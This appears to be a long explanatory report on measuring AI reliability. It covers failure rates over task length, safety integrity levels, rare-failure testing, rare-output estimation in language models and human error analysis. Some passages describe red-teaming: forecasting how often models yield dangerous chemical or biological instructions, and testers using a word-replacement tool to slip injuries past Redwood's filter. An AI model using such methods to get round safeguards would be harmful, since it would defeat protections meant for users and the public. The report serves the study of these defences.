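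*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a more controlled experiment, gives some support to the idea that tasks differ. It ran several models on a few types of task at increasing lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted best. In the others, success stayed high up to some critical length and then dropped. The rate of decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model, so averaging over types would produce a curve like the one in the invented example. However, the study couldn't have detected a chance of failure per step that falls over time, because the only alternatives it tested, a sudden drop and a straight-line decline in success, don't allow for one.

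Testers could get closer to an answer by running the same task many times, which removes the differences between tasks, and recording when each run goes wrong. If the hazard falls within a task, users can supervise a run less once it has started well. If tasks differ, users first need to know which kinds of task the agent can do.

The choice of curve matters even more for predicting high reliability. Ord noted that the constant-hazard model lets us calculate horizons at success rates such as 99%. For Opus 4.5, it gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the Weibull curve that matches the same model's 50% and 80% horizons gives about two and a half seconds. We can't yet test such predictions against each other because, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, their set of tasks was too small to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

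## Showing that failures are rare enough

METR's tasks can't measure success rates as high as 99% well, yet a 99% success rate would be far too low for the software that flies an aircraft. Engineers in critical industries often state the reliability they require as a safety integrity level (SIL), and each level corresponds to a tolerable failure rate. To show that an AI system meets such a rate, its developer needs evidence about failures that may never occur during testing.

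### The rates that industries demand

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. Each level has one tenfold range for failures per hour and another for failures per use. Lohn lists approximate counterparts for cars (from ISO 26262) and aircraft software (from DO-178C).

| IEC 61508 level | Failures per hour | Failures per use | Approximate counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
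| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Car level D |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Car levels B and C, aircraft level B |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Car level A |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Aircraft level C |

Lohn gives one rate per level, the upper edge of the band, so a paper that gives the lower edge would seem to disagree by a factor of ten. The aircraft levels also extend further in both directions, from about one failure in a billion hours for level A to one in a thousand for level D.

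For cars, the required level depends on the sum of the ratings mentioned earlier, for severity (1 to 3), likelihood (1 to 4) and difficulty of control (1 to 3). In the table that Lohn reproduces, a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and a lower total gives no level. A fault that could kill someone in a common situation, but that a driver can easily control, scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and needs level B. Without a driver, the rating for difficulty of control rises to 3, so the same fault scores 10 and needs level D.

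These rates are strict for a component that makes many decisions. The camera system described earlier, which classifies ten images a second, needs Lohn's accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet aircraft level D. The loosest car level is a thousand times stricter and allows one misread image in 36 billion. A system with the top-five error rate of the best image classifiers of 2020, a little over 1%, would have to wait more than ten hours between images to meet even level D.

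### Systems, parts and software

Safety levels apply to whole systems or functions, as Lohn points out, so a part can be less reliable than the system that contains it. Car makers can build a level D function from two level B parts if the parts fail independently. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as thick fog, both miss about one pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to share such causes, so a second network may add much less safety than a radar would.

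Some standards don't assign software a failure probability. The US military's MIL-STD-882E calls estimating one for a single software function "difficult at best". According to DO-178C, engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they do for random hardware failures. A valve wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a software fault causes the same failure whenever a triggering input arrives. The failure rate therefore depends on how often such inputs occur, which can differ between airports or between hospitals.

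Certifiers of conventional software instead rely heavily on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked it. This works less well for a neural network, because no line of its code specifies how it should recognize a pedestrian. Statistical tests therefore matter more for learned systems, but the reasons given in the standards for not relying on a single failure rate still apply.

Standards bodies have been adapting their methods to AI. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a standard for machine learning would need. A draft of the standard, called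 ED-324 or ARP6983, opened for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also planned to analyze the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a target date of June 2027.

CSET advises standards bodies not to adopt a single specification or test for reliability, because a system that adapts well to a new environment may still be easy to attack. Standards bodies would need to decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use and test those.

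### Three million trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 4.7 million trials in total. If the developer fixes the fault by retraining the model, the old trials no longer apply directly, because the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled.

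A system that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is slightly below one in a million, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate ten times lower has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate almost 60 times lower than the target.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) found that testing can take longer than training, even in a simulator. The researchers used about 300,000 attempts to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After training, the typical version fell once in 110,000 attempts, so a tester would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They also describe a car company for which one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million safe miles.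 By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show that its cars were worth deploying.

The trials also have to be independent. Three million camera frames at ten a second take 83 hours to record, and successive frames show almost the same scene. If each scene lasts ten seconds, those hours contain 30,000 scenes, and the bound per scene is one in 10,000.

The trials must also come from the distribution of inputs in use, since the overall failure rate is a weighted average over types of input. If snow makes up 0.1% of the test images and 1% of the images in use, failures in snow count for a tenth of what they should. Running more trials from the same test distribution would not correct this.

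Errors in the labels can also limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail 3,000 times in three million trials. Testers can recheck the apparent failures by hand, but they will still miss any error that the model and the labeller both made.

### How much prior evidence helps

Developers usually have some evidence that a system is reliable before they test it. They may have seen an earlier version work well, or have good reason to trust their methods. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much such evidence can reduce the testing needed for software that must almost never fail. They concluded that the reduction isn't enough for the strictest reliability requirements.

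Suppose, in a Bayesian calculation, that a certifier's confidence before testing is equivalent to m failure-free trials. After n more trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(m + n). If a team can run only 30,000 trials and wants to show a rate below one in a million, m must be about 2.97 million. The certifier must therefore be almost convinced before testing begins, and the tests add only 1% of the evidence. With no useful prior evidence, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another thousand.

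It is hard to justify as much confidence in a neural network as millions of trials would provide. When Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides, those that performed equally well on slides from the training hospitals performed very differently on slides from a new one. An earlier version's good record is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained model will perform, at least when the inputs also change.

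Regulators can also approve a small number of systems in a limited area and watch how they perform. Lohn notes that this is how self-driving cars began. Each trip tests the system on the real distribution, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. He adds that a limited trial is less suitable for a nuclear power plant, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Testing where failures are likely

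Testers can save trials by concentrating on dangerous situations and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. Suppose a car meets a flooded road on one trip in 100,000 and fails on 10% of those trips, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. On random trips, a tester would wait a million trips on average for one failure. Instead, the tester runs 1,000 trips and floods the road on half of them, which produces about 50 failures. Each result gets a weight:

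weight = frequency in real use / frequency in the test = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million. The tester has used a thousandth as many trips and seen 50 times as many failures.

The estimate depends on knowing how common floods are, and it covers only the dangers the tester thought of. The other 500 trips, on dry roads, produced no failures, but by the 3/n rule they show only that the failure rate on dry roads is below 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the target. With importance sampling, a tester needs far fewer trips to measure known dangers, but not to rule out unknown ones.

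Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to find the dangerous situations. Since the finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Train the network to predict f, the probability of failure from a given starting position.
2. Draw random starting positions and keep each one with probability √f, so that dangerous positions are more common.
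3. Run the agent from the positions kept, and count each failure as 1/√f.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of √f over all starting positions.

The last two steps correct for the selection, so a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as f is never zero where the agent can fail. The team counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate.

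| Task | Random runs needed for a good estimate 95% of the time | Guided runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Keeping a simulated humanoid standing | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a single failure was even faster. The guided search typically needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the network may assign the new ones a very low probability. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally very high when a test turns up one of these failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Both experiments also took place in simulators, where the team knew the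 exact distribution of starting positions, while nobody knows the corresponding distribution for real roads.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators on small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random text from one of eight defined distributions. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimator was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

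Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the frequency of input tokens that tend to raise the target output's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time and favouring texts that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two methods don't search for a triggering input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often the gap would close. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce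 the target. This assumes the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Taking the square root and converting back gives a typical error as a factor:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 7.5 |
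| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Even the best method was typically off by a factor of four or five. The errors would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, and a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. The models were also tiny, and a single unwanted token is easy to filter out, unlike a harmful plan that develops over many steps.

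Importance sampling did best, but it works only if it finds inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that this is sometimes practically impossible. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function (a program that scrambles text into a fixed-length code) produce a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate. A model's failure could in principle be just as hard to trigger deliberately, so Wu and Hilton still see value in methods that use activations.

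*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and data without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no trigger and estimated zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, it might keep the 10% of activations closest to producing the target, make varied copies of them, and repeat. If this takes six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

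The new method's estimates were less biased but varied more. It did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more. It relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and where the fit was poor, it sometimes greatly underestimated the probability. For a safety decision, a method that usually overestimates the probability may be the better choice, even if it is less accurate overall.

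### From a small sample to deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the model will behave across the larger number. Because a model's answers to the same query vary, even a query that it refuses almost every time has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. This probability contains more information than a single pass or fail, so the most failure-prone queries in a small sample can show a trend before any harmful answer appears.

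Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log p(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the sample. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, the most failure-prone query in 10,000 should reach about 0.2%, and the most failure-prone in 100,000 about 1.7%.

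The team tested this on queries for instructions on dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

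But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger samples helped. When the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and that ten queries are enough to show the trend. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the kind of query, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. If someone finds a new way to get around the model's refusals, the old trend may no longer hold. The study's longest forecasts covered up to a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand to a billion is a millionfold increase.

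### How long testers need to find a failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make a failure extremely rare in a simple task. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding any sentence in which a character was injured. They then hired people to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on the examples they found. Some of these testers had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

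Of 2,447 randomly sampled injuries, the classifier missed two before this adversarial training and two after it, a miss rate of 0.08% each time, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.26%. The test was too small to show whether the training had helped, since even a tenfold improvement would only have lowered the expected number of misses from 2 to 0.2. Collecting those injuries had already taken 100,033 labelled samples, because only 2.4% contained one. Achieving this low miss rate also meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless samples.

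The time testers needed to find a failure did reveal a difference:

| Average time to find one failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

This time is a measure of brittleness that can distinguish between systems even when they fail too rarely for random tests to compare them. By this measure, the classifier became about twice as robust, but a person with the tool could still defeat it in under half an hour. The times probably understate the effort needed to get past the finished filter, because the tool accepted any description of an injury that the classifier rated below 5%, while the filter used a much stricter threshold of about 0.2%.

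A search time can't be converted into a failure rate, because people looking for failures write sentences that would rarely occur by chance. The search time also depends on who is searching. The hired testers mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death, whereas Redwood's researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found direct injuries that the classifier missed.

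## How reliable people are

Whether an AI system's failure rate is acceptable often depends on how frequently people fail at the same job, and estimates of human failure rates differ enormously. By one well-known calculation, drivers make a fatal mistake once in ten billion decisions. Safety analysts at nuclear plants usually expect an operator to get between one in 1,000 and one in 100 actions wrong. These figures are compatible because the driving estimate includes only fatal mistakes, while most operator mistakes hurt nobody.

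### One fatal mistake in ten billion decisions

The calculation comes from *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author wanted to explain why self-driving cars had progressed more slowly than language and image models. The proposed answer was that benchmarks measure average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance. The argument about driving has four steps:

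1. About one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven.
2. A driver makes about 100 decisions per mile.
3. Drivers therefore make one fatal mistake in 100 million × 100, or ten billion, decisions.
4. The best AI model that the post cites, Redwood's filtered story-writer, was reliable 99.997% of the time, or all but once in about 33,000 outputs. People are therefore some five orders of magnitude more reliable.

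The post gives the drivers' reliability as 99.999999999%, but one failure in ten billion is 99.99999999%, which has one fewer nine. The percentages for airline flights and military shooting accidents also have one nine too many. After the correction, drivers are still about 300,000 times more reliable than the story-writer.

The ten-billion figure is the average rate of a very bad outcome across all drivers, roads and weather, not a worst case in the sense of the adversarial tests described earlier. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so one commenter argued that a self-driving car should have to match a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the right standard is the average driver if self-driving cars replace all drivers, and the average taxi driver, who is probably sober, if they replace taxi drivers.

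### Counting decisions and counting failures

The second step has the least support. As a commenter pointed out, drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many more decisions than that, and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. The failure rate would be one in 100 million if only one decision per mile could be fatal, and one in a trillion if we counted 10,000 steering movements per mile. The number of deaths is the same either way, so the number of nines depends partly on how finely we divide up the task.

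A rate per hour avoids this problem. At an average of 40 miles an hour, one death per 100 million miles is one per 2.5 million hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is within IEC 61508's range for SIL 2. This comparison still makes drivers look more reliable than they are, because the standard counts all dangerous failures and most dangerous failures on the road don't kill anyone.

The number of failures can be just as uncertain. To estimate how often people are offensive at work, the author starts from the 70 million customers that McDonald's serves each day and about one news story a year about an employee yelling racial slurs. If a tenth of such incidents reach the news, there are ten a year, or one per 2.5 billion customers. But nobody knows that share, and if it is one in 10,000, the rate is about one per 2.5 million customers.

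The post also covers recreational shooting, with about 500 accidental deaths a year in the US for some 10 billion rounds of ammunition. A commenter asked why suicides and murders shouldn't count, since they are deaths too. The reply was that intentional murder is more like an AI with the wrong goals than like an error. On that view, the figures measure how reliably people do what they intend and exclude intentional harm.

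### Mistakes that do no harm

If drivers made 100 decisions a mile and got one in 1,000 wrong, an error rate within the range that analysts assume for trained operators, they would make a mistake every ten miles and ten million mistakes for each death. Nearly all would end harmlessly because the driver steered back, someone else braked, or the road happened to be empty.

A few imperfect safeguards can produce a very low failure rate. Suppose a driver overlooks a stopped car once in 1,000 times, the automatic brakes fail to react once in 1,000 times, and the seat belt and airbag fail to save the driver in one crash in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is

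0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The driver has three nines and the whole system has nine.

As with the pair of pedestrian detectors, this holds only if the failures are independent. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give an example in which closing either of two valves would be enough. The operator has a 1% chance of failing to close the first and, if that happens, a 50% chance of failing to close the second, so both stay open once in 200 times. If the failures were independent and each had a 1% chance, both valves would stay open once in 10,000 times. A high chance of a second failure makes sense when the cause of the first, such as a misread instrument, is still there. On the road, if the driver overlooked the stopped car because of thick fog, the other two safeguards might each fail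 half the time, and the chance of a death would be 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000.

Correction also requires someone to notice the mistake in time. One commenter had read that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to detect and fix it. Kelly and Boring list other sources of recovery: alarms, automatic safety systems, and a second person who checks the work. These work less well for latent errors, such as a maintenance worker's mistake that stays hidden until an emergency. In their view, latent errors contribute to accidents at least as much as the mistakes that trigger the accidents.

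### Tasks and equipment that suit people

Engineers have spent a century adapting roads and cars to human mistakes. A commenter on the post said that in tests, drivers using joysticks steered more precisely than drivers using wheels but crashed more often, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. Surgery was once much deadlier, and surgeons became safer through better tools, procedures and training. Some of the nines of reliability in the post are therefore due to the design of the equipment people use.

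Another commenter replied that it doesn't matter whether the reliability is inborn, because people are still the more reliable choice for the job if they can use the existing procedures and an AI can't. That is right for an employer choosing between them today, but it is a weaker guide to how they would compare if engineers redesigned the job around the AI's mistakes.

The post's examples also favour people. As one commenter put it, "Humans are very reliable agents for tasks which humans are very reliable for." If people often killed someone while driving, there would be fewer cars or much lower speed limits. Jobs that people do badly, such as long calculations, have mostly gone to machines and don't appear in the post.

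The last step of the argument compares a real death with a fictional injury that Redwood's filter missed. An equal comparison would count either every misjudged distance on the road or only the model outputs that killed someone. One commenter thought that people are probably worse than deep learning at identifying what is in an image in under a second. On this account, caution keeps drivers safe, because they slow down when they see something puzzling ahead. The commenter also guessed that a program for reading handwritten digits could reach six or seven nines of reliability if it could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. The standard test has only 10,000 digits, so by the 3/n rule even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

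These objections don't refute the post's practical point that a machine that takes over the whole job of driving has to match the death rate people achieve with all their safeguards. But the calculation doesn't show that a driver's individual judgements are five orders of magnitude better than a model's.

### How analysts estimate human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes. Its basic measure is the human error probability, the number of errors at a task divided by the opportunities for error. Kelly and Boring put this probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for average performance, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for exceptionally good performance. Under poor conditions, people may fail one time in ten or every time. Kelly and Boring note that hardware is typically much more reliable than people, and that regulators may be tempted to ask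 for unrealistically low human error rates.

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst using it works through these steps:

1. Break the task into small actions, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve.
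2. Look up a basic error probability for each action in the handbook's tables.
3. Adjust it for conditions such as stress and the design of the equipment.
4. Adjust it again where one error makes the next more likely.
5. Draw a tree of the possible sequences, including chances to recover, and add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

In Kelly and Boring's example, operators have to restore power to two circuits, with a 1% chance of failure for each, and then close at least one of the two valves, with a 0.5% chance of failure. Adding the three probabilities gives a 2.5% chance of failing overall. The exact figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 2.48%, so addition is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

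HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker because it treats the task as a whole. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, including these six:

| Type of task | Basic error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Routine, highly practised and quick | 2% |
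| Changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar, done by a highly trained person with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% |
| Responding to a command with the help of an automated supervisory system | 0.002% |

The analyst then chooses from 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier M, and the analyst judges what proportion p of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1:

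human error probability = basic probability × product over conditions of [(M − 1) × p + 1]

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, work through a case in which someone follows a procedure. Under ideal conditions, the probability of an error is 0.3%. Inexperience can multiply this by up to 3, but only 0.4 of the full effect applies here, so the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The task also requires the opposite of the person's usual technique, which multiplies the probability by 6, and the person largely misjudges the risk, which multiplies it by 3.4. The probability of an error is therefore 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4, or 11%.

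Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed the multipliers. These are some of the values they give:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Time of day (about 3 a.m. compared with 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
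| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 |

Stress has a surprisingly small effect compared with time pressure. Bell and Williams raised its error multiplier from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, including one in which more anxious people made 2.2 times as many errors as less anxious ones.

### How accurate the estimates are

Williams, who created HEART, co-wrote and co-funded that review. He and Bell went through about 25,000 papers and abstracts, found 180 papers with usable data, and kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. They kept some because new evidence supported them, and others only because they found no evidence against them. The multipliers are worst-case estimates based partly on the reviewers' judgement.

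Independent tests suggest that the methods are roughly right. In a study described in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), Kirwan asked 30 analysts to estimate error rates for 30 tasks using THERP, HEART or a third method. He already knew the true rates, nearly all of them from plant operations or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten. That is a generous standard, since any estimate from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30 meets it when the true rate is 1 in 300. In an earlier European exercise with 15 teams, many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude even after the organizers had removed differences in how the teams broke down the tasks.

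Direct measurements of human error at work are scarcer than estimates. In a simulated factory that Boring and colleagues describe, Zimolong had 48 people watch machines and shut them down for maintenance before they broke. They failed 2.9% of the time, while THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the adjustment for conditions. Some failures may have been deliberate risks rather than mistakes, because participants had an incentive to delay the shutdown and finish more parts.

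Maguire compared HEART's predictions for aircrews with error rates from US Army accident records, and the two agreed within a factor of ten. Crews seldom report errors that don't lead to an incident, so Maguire had to adjust for the unreported ones. Observing people at work would catch many more of these harmless errors.

### People in unfamiliar situations

HEART's figures suggest that people can be brittle too. If people normally get a procedure wrong 0.3% of the time, the predicted error rate for someone completely unfamiliar with it is 0.003 × 17, or 5.1%. If time is also very short, the predicted rate is 0.003 × 17 × 11, or 56%, which is almost the same as HEART's separate figure for unfamiliar tasks done at speed.

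The first of these changes looks more serious if we count errors than if we measure accuracy. The person's accuracy falls from 99.7% to 94.9%, so by the ratio that Corso and colleagues use for machines, the person keeps about 95% of it. But the person makes 17 times as many errors, which is what matters in a nuclear plant.

Psychologists explain the rise by how people control their actions. Kelly and Boring describe three modes, taken from Rasmussen. In skill-based behaviour, a practised person acts almost automatically. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, the situation is new and the person has to work out what to do, which takes far more mental effort. SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants, partly reflects this difference. According to Bell and Holroyd, its assumed error rate is one in 1,000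 for carrying out an action and one in 100 for diagnosing a problem.

The evidence is weakest for the unfamiliar situations that matter most in a comparison with AI. Kirwan's 30 tasks included no knowledge-based behaviour. Real emergencies are rare, and Boring and colleagues doubt that even 1,000 simulator trials, which would be too expensive to run, would be enough to check a predicted error rate of one in 1,000. HEART's multiplier for unfamiliarity applies to a whole task, not to a strange input during a familiar one, so we can't use it to estimate how much more often an experienced driver makes a mistake when a sofa is lying on the motorway.

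### What each figure measures

The figures for human reliability cover three cases: a person alone, a person who has chances to correct mistakes, and a whole system that includes equipment, procedures and other people.

| Figure | Failure rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average human error probability, before any recovery | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 actions | Person alone |
| Missed shutdowns in the simulated factory | 2.9% | Person with time to correct a late response |
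| HEART's completely familiar task | 1 in 2,500 | Person with time to correct mistakes |
| HEART's task with an automated supervisor | 1 in 50,000 | Person and machine together |
| Deaths in cosmetic surgery, as the 2022 post gives them | About 1 in 300,000 operations | Whole system |
| US road deaths | About 1 in 100 million miles | Whole system |
| Fatal driving decisions | 1 in 10 billion | Whole system's rate divided by an assumed number of decisions |

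Each human figure is a fair comparison for a different kind of machine system. A classifier's error rate on single images should be compared with that of a person who gets one look at each image, and an agent that can check its work and try again should be compared with a person who can do the same. The death rate on the roads is a standard for a complete self-driving car, with its sensors, brakes and remote operators. Comparing a bare model with the ten-billion figure includes the benefit of seat belts and road design on the human side but gives the model no safeguards.

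## People and machines on the same inputs

Accident rates partly reflect the help people get from equipment, procedures and colleagues. Researchers can remove most of that help by showing people and models the same images, or playing them the same recordings. In such experiments with distorted photographs, people were far more robust than neural networks in 2018. By 2025, the best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions in a test designed to be unfamiliar to the models.

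### People ahead, then a narrowing gap

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet, using twelve kinds of image distortion. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Across 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better when images were rotated, blurred or covered in noise. Under strong noise, one of the networks classified almost every image as a bottle.

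The team then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion outperformed people on it but often failed on others. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. This is brittleness in the strict sense, since the network did very well within narrow bounds and failed just outside them. The participants had never seen many of these distortions either, so their results show that a visual system can cope with new kinds of images.

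Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. A standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, averaged 55.9% accuracy. A model trained on 14 million images averaged 73.3%, above the human average, and Noisy Student, trained with 300 million, reached 82.9%. The amount of training data made more difference than the design of the network. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, but people still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

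The team left out conditions in which people averaged below 20% accuracy, because error patterns mean little when people are guessing. This may have excluded some conditions in which models could still recognize objects and people could not. However, models trained on web images had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, so part of their gain may come from familiarity with the distortions.

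### Six distortions meant to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to remove that advantage by inventing six distortions that hardly occur on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, and tested 58 models and 19 students on the resulting images. The students completed 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to pick a category.

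The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are two large image models, and EVA-G had the highest overall score.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from small unrelated pictures of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
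| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
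| Average | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% |

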